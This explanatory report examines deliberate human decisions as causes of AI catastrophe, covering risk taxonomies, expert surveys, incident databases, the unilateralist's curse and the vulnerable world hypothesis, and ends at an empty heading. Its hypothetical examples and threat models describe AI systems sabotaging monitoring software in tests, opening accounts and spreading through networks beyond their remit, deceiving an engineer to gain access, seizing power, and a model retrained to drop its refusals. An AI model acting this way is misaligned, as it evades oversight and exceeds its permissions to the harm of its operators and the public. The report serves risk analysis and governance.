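# Deliberate human choices as a cause of AI catastrophe, and how to prepare for them

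## Which human decisions count

People own the computers that AI systems run on, pay for them and can usually switch them off. A human decision may therefore be among the causes of a catastrophe in which AI plays a part, meaning widespread harm that is hard to reverse. Sometimes the person deciding knows that serious harm is possible and goes ahead anyway. Better engineering may not prevent a deliberate choice like this, as it could a technical fault. The choice also differs from most crime, because the person may hold a respectable office and break no law.

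People often picture this as someone "flipping the switch". The phrase covers at least four decisions.

A person can switch on a system known to be dangerous. Suppose a company's testers report that its new model sabotages their monitoring software in one trial out of fifty. The chief executive reads the report and releases the model that week because a rival is about to launch.

A person can refuse to turn a system off. For example, a freight company might find that its AI route-planning software has started opening cloud-computing accounts in the company's name. The operations director might leave it running over the weekend because stopping it would strand two thousand lorries.

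A person can use an AI system to cause harm. For example, a member of a doomsday sect could get an obedient model to help plan an attack on a city.

A person can also cause harm by disabling an AI's safeguards or by cutting off an AI that others depend on. For example, a student might download a model, retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and post the result online. Or a minister in a dispute with an AI supplier might order its service cut off, knowing that forty hospitals use it to dispatch ambulances and have no substitute.

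### The systems and the terms

These examples mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition that includes leading specialised models and the robots and other systems built on them. It sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances.

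The freight company's software is an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with relatively little human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent keeps working until it finishes or somebody stops it, so even putting off a decision has consequences.

The student's model is open-weight, which means its developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The student removed a safeguard, a measure meant to keep a system from causing harm. Safeguards include trained refusals, filters, account checks and limits on access.

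Loss of control is harder to define. Broadly, it means that human oversight no longer constrains an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have no definition they can act on, and proposes three degrees. Its "bounded" loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but not impossible, to contain. The choice of definition matters to anyone who can shut a system down, because under the stricter one the means of shutdown has more or less failed already, while in a bounded case a late decision to stop could still prevent much of the harm.

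People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects the distinctions that other writers have drawn. In active loss of control, the system undermines its overseers, while in passive loss of control, people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. Either can be intentional or unintentional.

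### Misuse, accident and structure

People usually divide AI risks by what went wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the two standard categories at the time, misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. In an accident, the system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

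Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into accidents and misuse left out structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. A structural risk would stay about the same if a single person behaved better. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one much-debated account, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

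Later schemes keep this division and refine it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by what drives them: an adversarial user (misuse), an adversarial AI (misalignment), the complexity of the world (mistakes), or incentives and culture (structural risks). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue" AIs.

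Of the four decisions, only turning a system to harmful ends fits neatly into any of these schemes. The chief executive with the alarming test report, for example, is not an adversary, because she wishes nobody harm. Her model may well be an adversary, and her rival's launch date provides the incentive. DeepMind's scheme would therefore split her decision between two categories, one for the model and one for the incentive, and neither covers the choice she made.

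### The MIT causal taxonomy

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) does better because it directly records who acted. It gathers 1,612 descriptions of risk from 65 earlier documents and codes 1,390 of them on three points. Entity records whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk. Intent records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each point also has an "other" category for unclear cases. The collection has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

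The four decisions, with disabling split in two, fall into the taxonomy roughly as follows.

| Decision | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a system known to be dangerous | Human | Intentional if harm is the expected result, otherwise unclear | After deployment for a public release; before it for use inside the developer |
| Refusing to turn a system off | Human, if holding back counts as a decision | Intentional if harm is the expected result, otherwise unclear | Usually after |
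| Turning a system to harmful ends | Human | Intentional | Usually after |
| Disabling safeguards | Human | Intentional if the person expects harm to follow, unclear if they only hope it will not | After, for a released model; before, if the developer's own staff do it |
| Disabling a service on which others depend | Human | Intentional if harm is the expected result | After |

Two of the taxonomy's definitions cause trouble, and one of them is the definition of intent. If a chief executive puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty, she doesn't expect disaster, but it would hardly surprise her. The taxonomy has no natural place for harm that people know is possible but think unlikely, and many deliberate choices carry that kind of risk. The test for a deliberate choice is wider and requires only that the person knew serious harm was possible.

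The other difficulty is that Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed only once end users, and not just its developers, are using it. By that definition, a company that runs a dangerous model only for its own research has not deployed it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies AI research as a sensitive setting. Anyone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist should read "before deployment" as including systems that developers are already using.

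Humans are coded as the cause of 39% of the risks, and AI systems as the cause of 41%. The most common combination is a human acting intentionally after deployment (18% of all risks), followed by an AI system causing unintended harm after deployment (15%). These are shares of the risks described in 65 documents. They show that deliberate human action is a common topic among people who write about AI risk, but they don't measure how likely any of these risks is to occur.

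Records of actual events look different. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, 988 incidents are classified under the same taxonomy, with an AI system as the main cause of 699 and a human as the main cause of 281. These counts are weak evidence that people matter less in practice than on paper, because software assigned the labels and each incident could have only one main cause. The coding also probably misses human intent in many cases. It labels 416 incidents as intentional, so even if those included every incident not attributed to an AI, at least 127 would have to be intentional acts by an AI. Many of those probably had a person with a purpose behind them.

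### Borderline cases

Recklessness is the most common hard case. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event, when the danger may have been painfully obvious and people failed to take it seriously. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he writes. Several researchers disagreed with him about the word. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as claiming that much of the risk of extinction may lie in negligence, somewhere between accident and misuse. That claim seems more important than the choice of word.

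*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the term "willful indifference" for part of this middle ground. It classifies societal harms by asking, in order, whether a unified group created the technology, whether the creators expected it to have a major impact, whether they foresaw harm, and whether they intended that harm. Creators are willfully indifferent if they foresee harm but don't intend it, typically because they are pursuing profit or influence. The chief executive fits this description. The freight company's director shows similar indifference, but the classification covers only a technology's creators, and he didn't create anything.

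Recklessness counts as a deliberate choice, but plain ignorance does not. In practice, telling them apart requires evidence of what a person knew, and introspection is a poor guide. Rob Bensinger, who also replied to Krueger, warned that a researcher who hears of "recklessness risk" may notice that he does not feel reckless at work and conclude that the term does not apply to him. It is easier to establish what someone had been told, and when, than how careful they felt. For example, showing that a chief executive received a written test result would largely settle what they knew.

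Competitive pressure makes it harder to say whose choice led to a disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

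That was a deliberate choice by the test of knowledge, because people disabled a safeguard whose purpose they understood. It was still deliberate even though they were under pressure, but the pressure does change the remedy. If the next team under the same pressure would also have switched off the brake, dismissing this team achieves little, and the useful changes are to regulation, liability and how a company sets its deadlines.

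Under pressure, people's separate choices can also combine to produce an outcome that nobody chose. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Each firm had chosen only to run its own algorithm. Such an event involves none of the four decisions unless someone sees the whole pattern, has the power to interrupt it and chooses not to.

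When an official freezes, it can be unclear whether she made a decision. Suppose a duty officer learns at two in the morning that an agent is spreading through government networks. She has the authority to order a shutdown but does not do so until eight. The MIT taxonomy attributes a risk to humans when it stems from a human "decision or action". If she considered a shutdown and chose to wait until her superior woke up, she decided to keep the system running in the meantime. If she panicked, or did not realize she had the authority, she made no decision, and the agent remains the main cause. The difference matters to a court, but someone writing an emergency plan can treat both cases alike, because in each the system runs until somebody acts, and it would help to settle in advance what happens if the duty officer gives no order.

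A choice is harder to classify when an AI has persuaded the person who makes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion and deception among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. It also says that people who have grown attached to AI systems may try to remove their restrictions for ethical reasons, but stresses that nobody knows how common such motives are. Suppose that after weeks of conversation with an agent, an engineer gives it access to systems it should not reach. If the agent falsely told him the change was routine, he did not know that serious harm was possible, so the deliberate choice was not his and the case belongs with loss of control. If he understood the danger and came to think the agent deserved its freedom, the choice was his, even if the agent persuaded him. If attachment dulled his sense of the danger, the case falls between these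 two, and a scheme that allows only one main cause will misdescribe it.

### Why the categories overlap

A system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. A single catastrophe can easily involve both a misaligned system and bad human decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control would require three things: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. The third is a human decision, and a misaligned model that nobody runs harms no one. How much harm it can do once running depends on further choices, such as whether people give it access to power grids, banks or the internet, and whether they let it open accounts or spend money without asking.

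The condition about knowledge keeps the label from applying to every AI disaster that follows a human decision. If a developer tests a model honestly, finds nothing wrong and releases it, the release doesn't count as a deliberate choice in this sense, even if it turns out badly. The label does apply when a developer finds the sabotage and releases the model anyway. The resulting disaster then has two causes, the sabotage and the choice to release, and either would have been worth removing.

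Bensinger describes a would-be dictator who tries to seize power with an AI, fails to align it, and loses control of it. Bensinger calls this an accident, reasoning that the dictator's wishes make no difference once he cannot achieve them. This classification makes sense for someone studying how the AI fails, but it leaves out an opportunity to prevent the disaster, since stopping the dictator would have worked as well as fixing the AI.

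In the reverse case, the system does as it is told. In a later exchange with Krueger, Steven Byrnes imagined two countries at war whose generals each order an AI to win. Both systems obey, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse; Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended that result. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an opinion piece, calls obedience a greater danger than rebellion. Most of its examples, though, involve badly chosen goals, as with a video recommender that promotes controversy to keep people watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such goals as a source of misalignment.

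In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Overlap between misuse and loss of control also makes risk estimates for each category hard to interpret. An expert who gives a separate probability for each may have counted a would-be dictator in both estimates or in neither.

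## What experts estimate

No AI catastrophe of the kind that worries people has happened yet, so nobody can count how many began with a deliberate choice. Researchers have instead asked experts for their guesses, but they have used different definitions and time periods and have often asked people who were already worried. Databases of real incidents also provide evidence, though about much smaller harms.

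### How a catastrophe might come about

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and gave a probability for each of several explanations.

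Three of the explanations involve AI systems taking control. In one, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and takes over. The other two come from an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one of these, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as a low rate of reported crime, until people no longer control the future. In the other, systems that picked up arbitrary goals in training seize influence.

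Two further explanations involve deliberate human action. Under "war", the immediate cause is such an action, for example the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. Under "misuse", one or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside any war that AI helped cause. Respondents could also choose "other".

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Although the medians for the five scenarios were similar, respondents disagreed about how likely each one was. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

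Summaries of this survey give war and misuse quite different shares, because their writers combine the same 75 answers in different ways.

| Method | War and misuse | War, misuse and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the medians | 20–25% | 40–45% |
| Rescale the medians so that all six total 100% | 26–33% | 52–60% |
| Use the means | 26%, or 30–36% | 51%, or 55–61% |

The means have two entries because the published figures conflict. Clarke and his co-authors put the mean for each of the five scenarios between 15% and 18%, which implies at least 30% for war and misuse together. A later breakdown gives 26% for the two, apparently calculated by subtracting 49% for the three takeover scenarios and 25% for "other" from 100%.

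Adding medians is the least reliable method, although Martin (2024) uses it in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* to assign around 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other". If three respondents each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%. The medians then add up to 30%, even though each person's answers add up to 100%. Similarly, the survey's medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent's own total for those three was 50%. If everyone's answers added up to 100%, the median total for everything else was also 50%. The fairest short summary is therefore an even split between AI takeover and everything else, with war and misuse making up a little over half of everything else.

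Even that figure does not measure how much of the risk comes from human decisions. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, so human decisions contribute to every case. Gradual takeover, for example, probably requires people to keep deploying the systems under competitive pressure after others have warned them of the danger. That would often be a deliberate choice, but the survey counts it under takeover. The share for war and misuse is therefore probably closer to a lower bound on the share involving deliberate choices than to an estimate of it.

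The definition also covers harm from too little AI. One reader pointed out that it would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The survey's designers had intended to include such cases but conceded that respondents may not have realised this.

### Which kind of misuse looks worst

Martin's report breaks down misuse, which the survey left vague. He defines it as existential risk from human decisions about AI, as opposed to AI systems that work against their operators. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), a summary from the group that published the report, the term covers reckless deployment as well as intentional harm. Misuse in this sense is fairly close to deliberate human choice.

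He scored each scenario from 1 to 10 for how likely it is and for how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe, then compared four groups.

Martin ranked war first, with high severity and moderate plausibility, because wars have caused mass destruction before, escalation gives them a clear way to do so again, and particular AI technologies could make them more likely. For instance, an AI system that can find an enemy's hidden missiles might tempt a government to strike first. Of the weapons he examined, he thought bioweapons and cyberattacks were the most pressing because they depend heavily on software and could become available to more people.

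He rated a stable worldwide totalitarian regime as severe but not very plausible. He considered "decay", a gradual weakening of society through unemployment, misinformation or the spread of dangerous weapons, plausible but less likely to be fatal, except for mass terrorism with AI-designed weapons, which he thought might be as great a threat as war. He gave no firm rating to the last group, futures that seem acceptable to people but involve a great loss, such as continued animal suffering.

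Martin says the scores rest on intuition, not rigorous analysis. They also depend on the assumptions that AI will advance over years and that AI systems will be aligned well enough for misuse to be the main worry. His ranking can help someone decide which kinds of misuse to study first, but it cannot show that misuse is a greater danger than misalignment, because he largely set misalignment aside. Goldstein and Sastry make a more general complaint in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether people's concerns about malicious use overstate or understate the risk.

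### The next five years

A team from MIT and the University of Queensland has since tried to quantify individual risks over a much shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

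Each expert rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

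The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no further protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
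|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The categories only loosely match the decisions this report covers. "Weapons and cyberattacks" requires a person to use AI as a weapon, so it is the clearest case of misuse. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, as the chief executive with the alarming test report did. "Power centralisation" is much broader than a coup. It includes any concentration of wealth and power among AI's owners that leaves others worse off, and much of that could be legal. This breadth may explain why the panel gave it 18% while Martin thought global totalitarianism implausible.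 No category covers a refusal to switch a system off.

We also can't add the human-caused rows together and compare the total with misaligned AI. An AI that helps make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated. The gap between weapons (21%) and misaligned AI (about 17%) is also small compared with the interval around the weapons estimate (15.1% to 27.5%).

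The estimate is also hard to interpret because the threshold for catastrophe covers very different kinds of harm. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, as would a pandemic that killed two million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The experts gave one probability for all kinds of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% refers to very expensive cyberattacks and how much to mass death, a distinction that would matter to an insurer or a public health agency.

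There are also reasons to think the figures are too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Research on long-range forecasting has found that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, though much of that difference comes from how catastrophe was defined, as one of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues found their results within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is only somewhat reassuring because a figure ten times lower than 21% would be about 2%.

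The effect of mitigation may be more useful than the absolute numbers. With mitigation, the probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while power centralisation fell only from 18% to 11%. Competitive dynamics started lower and fell further, so the difference cannot be explained entirely by the researchers' caution that higher risks have more room to fall. The experts seem to have thought it easier to slow a race than to undo a concentration of power, which one of them called "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". However, the researchers did not specify the mitigations, so two experts who gave the same answer may have had different policies in mind.

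The panel also judged who was responsible for each of the 24 risks. It rated the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of them, including those in which an AI system malfunctions. This suggests that experts attribute much of AI risk to choices made in a few companies and governments. However, the researchers' definition of responsibility combined causing a harm with having the duty and ability to prevent it, so the ratings are not purely judgments about causes.

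### What safety leaders want more work on

In February 2026, the organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

The organisers asked which problems should receive more or fewer resources than they do now, but not how much of that risk comes from human decisions. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards fewer resources. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, while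 those who expected this later leaned clearly towards fewer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a numerical estimate for one version of human takeover, in which a chief executive seizes power.

A person can think a risk is smaller and still want to spend more on it because few people work on it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that respondents consider human takeover the greater danger. One respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a larger budget for everything, and others a fixed budget in which more for one problem means less for another.

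A critic made the more basic objection that the organisers had chosen people partly for their shared views, then given them widely read memos, some of which argued for more work on human takeover. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. One organiser accepted that the invitations leaned towards one school of thought, but replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos and that attendees themselves had voted up the memos on this subject.

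The results of such surveys depend partly on who is asked. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that when Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014, those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. The 43 votes are decent evidence that one influential group has come to see human takeover as neglected, but weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

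### What incident records show about intent

Records of real events might reduce the need to rely on opinion. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the initiative's tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* shows that the share of AI incidents caused intentionally has risen in recent years. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, and tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Much of the growth in intentional harm therefore probably comes from people who fake a face or a voice to steal money or humiliate someone. These figures are good evidence that people misuse AI tools once they are cheap and easy to use, but they don't help much in predicting whether a government would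 start an AI-assisted war or a company would release a model it knew to be dangerous.

The trend may also partly reflect what people choose to report. Members of the public and experts submit reports voluntarily, and a faked video of a politician is much easier to notice than a decision made inside a company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) concludes that developers and users of AI report too few incidents, and that poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law cause many of the known ones. The MIT team has spot-checked the software's labels but has not yet finished validating them systematically.

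Intent depends on what somebody knew, and news reports often do not reveal that. After the Uber crash, for example, only an investigation revealed the engineers' decision about the emergency brake. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams investigate aviation accidents extensively in this way, while AI incident databases began as community efforts. Without similar investigations, the AI records will tend to miss deliberate choices in which nobody wanted the harm.

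Incident databases also leave out choices that turned out well. If ten companies ignore a serious warning and one of them causes harm, only that one is likely to appear in them. To estimate how dangerous it is to ignore such warnings, an analyst would also need to know about the other nine.

### Misaligned AI or human choice

People who think misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk argue that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to take power from people, and may succeed if it is more capable than they are. According to *X-Risk Scenarios*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Google DeepMind's alignment team reached a consensus that existential risk will most likely come from such a system. Human wrongdoers have weaknesses that a misaligned AI might lack. They usually need helpers, and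 most want to go on living in the world they attack. The survivors of even a terrible war may also be able to rebuild.

The case that deliberate human choices could cause an AI catastrophe does not depend on predicting what goals an AI will acquire. People already start wars and seize power, and Martin argues that past wars let us set a minimum for the chance of another large one, whereas there has never been an AI takeover. Success in alignment could also make human choice a larger part of the risk, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an obedient system would serve people with terrible aims too. Opinion has moved somewhat in this direction. In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents thought a sudden takeover by a single superintelligence was less likely than they had when they entered the field, although some may have changed their estimate only because they came to think that another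 disaster would happen first.

Much of this disagreement arises because experts were answering different questions. When the question is about disasters within five years that cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, experts rate weapons and cyberattacks at least as highly as misaligned AI. When researchers in 2021 considered extinction or something equally permanent, with no time limit, they assigned about half the probability to AI takeover. Both judgements could be right, because a disaster can be terrible without being permanent, and AI systems may become much more capable after 2030. The five-year figures are probably more useful for protecting a hospital network, and the long-term ones for deciding whether to train a far more capable model.

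The ranking hardly matters for some decisions. A rule that stops a company from releasing a model after an alarming test result would reduce the risks from both misaligned AI and misuse. The ranking matters more for measures that address only one of them, such as checks on who may buy access to a model, which do little against a system that acts on its own. How much to spend on such checks also depends on how many people could do serious harm with the model, and none of these researchers asked their experts that.

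## Why a few willing people can be enough

Suppose N people could each cause a catastrophe alone, each does so in a given year with probability p, and they decide independently. Each person does nothing with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each willing person has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. With ten such people, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 1%. With a thousand, it is about 63%. The risk also grows over time, so with ten people the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years is about 39%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many people would attempt any particular AI-assisted attack or how likely each would be to cause a catastrophe.

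The formula also holds only if people decide independently, which they often don't. In the extreme case, either all thousand people act for the same reason or none do, and the yearly chance that anyone acts is only 0.1%. In a milder and probably more realistic case, one year in ten brings a severe political crisis, each person has a 1% chance of acting in a crisis year, and nobody acts in other years. Each person's average is still 0.1% a year, but the chance that at least one person acts in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. However, about ten people would act in a crisis year, and that many attacks might destroy a society that could survive one.

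### When everyone means well

The few people willing to act need not be malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which every member wants what is best for everybody and any member can act alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

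"The Unilateralist's Curse" models each person's estimate of an act's value to the world as the true value plus a random error. A person acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of making an error greater than 1 and acting. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one person acts is 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten. In the group of ten, the harmful act will probably happen even though, on average, more than eight people correctly judge it to be harmful.

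Nobody in this group is selfish or biased. The average of their estimates is close to −1, and it tends to get closer as the group grows. But the most optimistic member decides what happens, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, if ten companies have each trained a similar model and one publishes its weights, such a model is public even if the other nine withhold theirs. The curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. The most pessimistic member can then block it, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution.

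The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if they don't know who else is in the same position, or if describing a discovery is dangerous. People may still disagree even after hearing all the same arguments.

Another remedy is for each person to discount her own judgement. Her decision only makes a difference if everybody else has decided against the act, so she should ask what the act is probably worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for acts whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. They don't need to communicate, but each needs a rough idea of how many others can act.

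People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following the law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974, for instance, American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. But it can be hard to decide who should vote, because a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the act harmful. If only the leading AI companies voted on releasing a dangerous model, researchers who had refused to work for them on safety grounds would have no say.

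Deferring to the group can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same security clearance presumably thought leaking was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

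Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may be better at remembering the mavericks who turned out to be right than those who did damage. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. The objection seems strongest when the group has its own reasons for silence, as Ellsberg's colleagues did, or when someone can undo the act. It is much weaker for publishing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back. An employee who discovers that her company is hiding an alarming test result is closer to Ellsberg's position, but she can take the result to a regulator and let someone else make the final decision.

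### The vulnerable world hypothesis

None of these remedies restrains a person who wants to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made such people powerful enough to destroy civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that they are.

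Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

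He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Whose choices matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs that anyone can build from glass, metal and a battery | The few who want destruction |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives | Leaders of a few states or organisations |
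| 2b | A slightly harmful act benefits so many people that the harm adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Almost everybody |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody who knows of the danger |

Only easy destruction depends on the apocalyptic residual. A chief executive who releases a dangerous model because a rival is about to launch is responding to a bad incentive with normal motives, so her case belongs under type 2a. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which the leader in a race to build superintelligent AI must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to a competitor willing to take more risk.

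Where destruction is easy, Bostrom thinks reducing the number of people who want to do harm would achieve little. Even halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten or ten thousand to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving helps in 5% to 10% of cases.

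The risk is easier to reduce when only a small, identifiable group can do harm. If ten people each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, removing access for five of them halves the risk. Bostrom agrees that screening laboratory staff could make a real difference in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while using it still requires special equipment and training. The same would be true of a dangerous AI model that only its developer's staff can run.

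### Surveillance and tyranny

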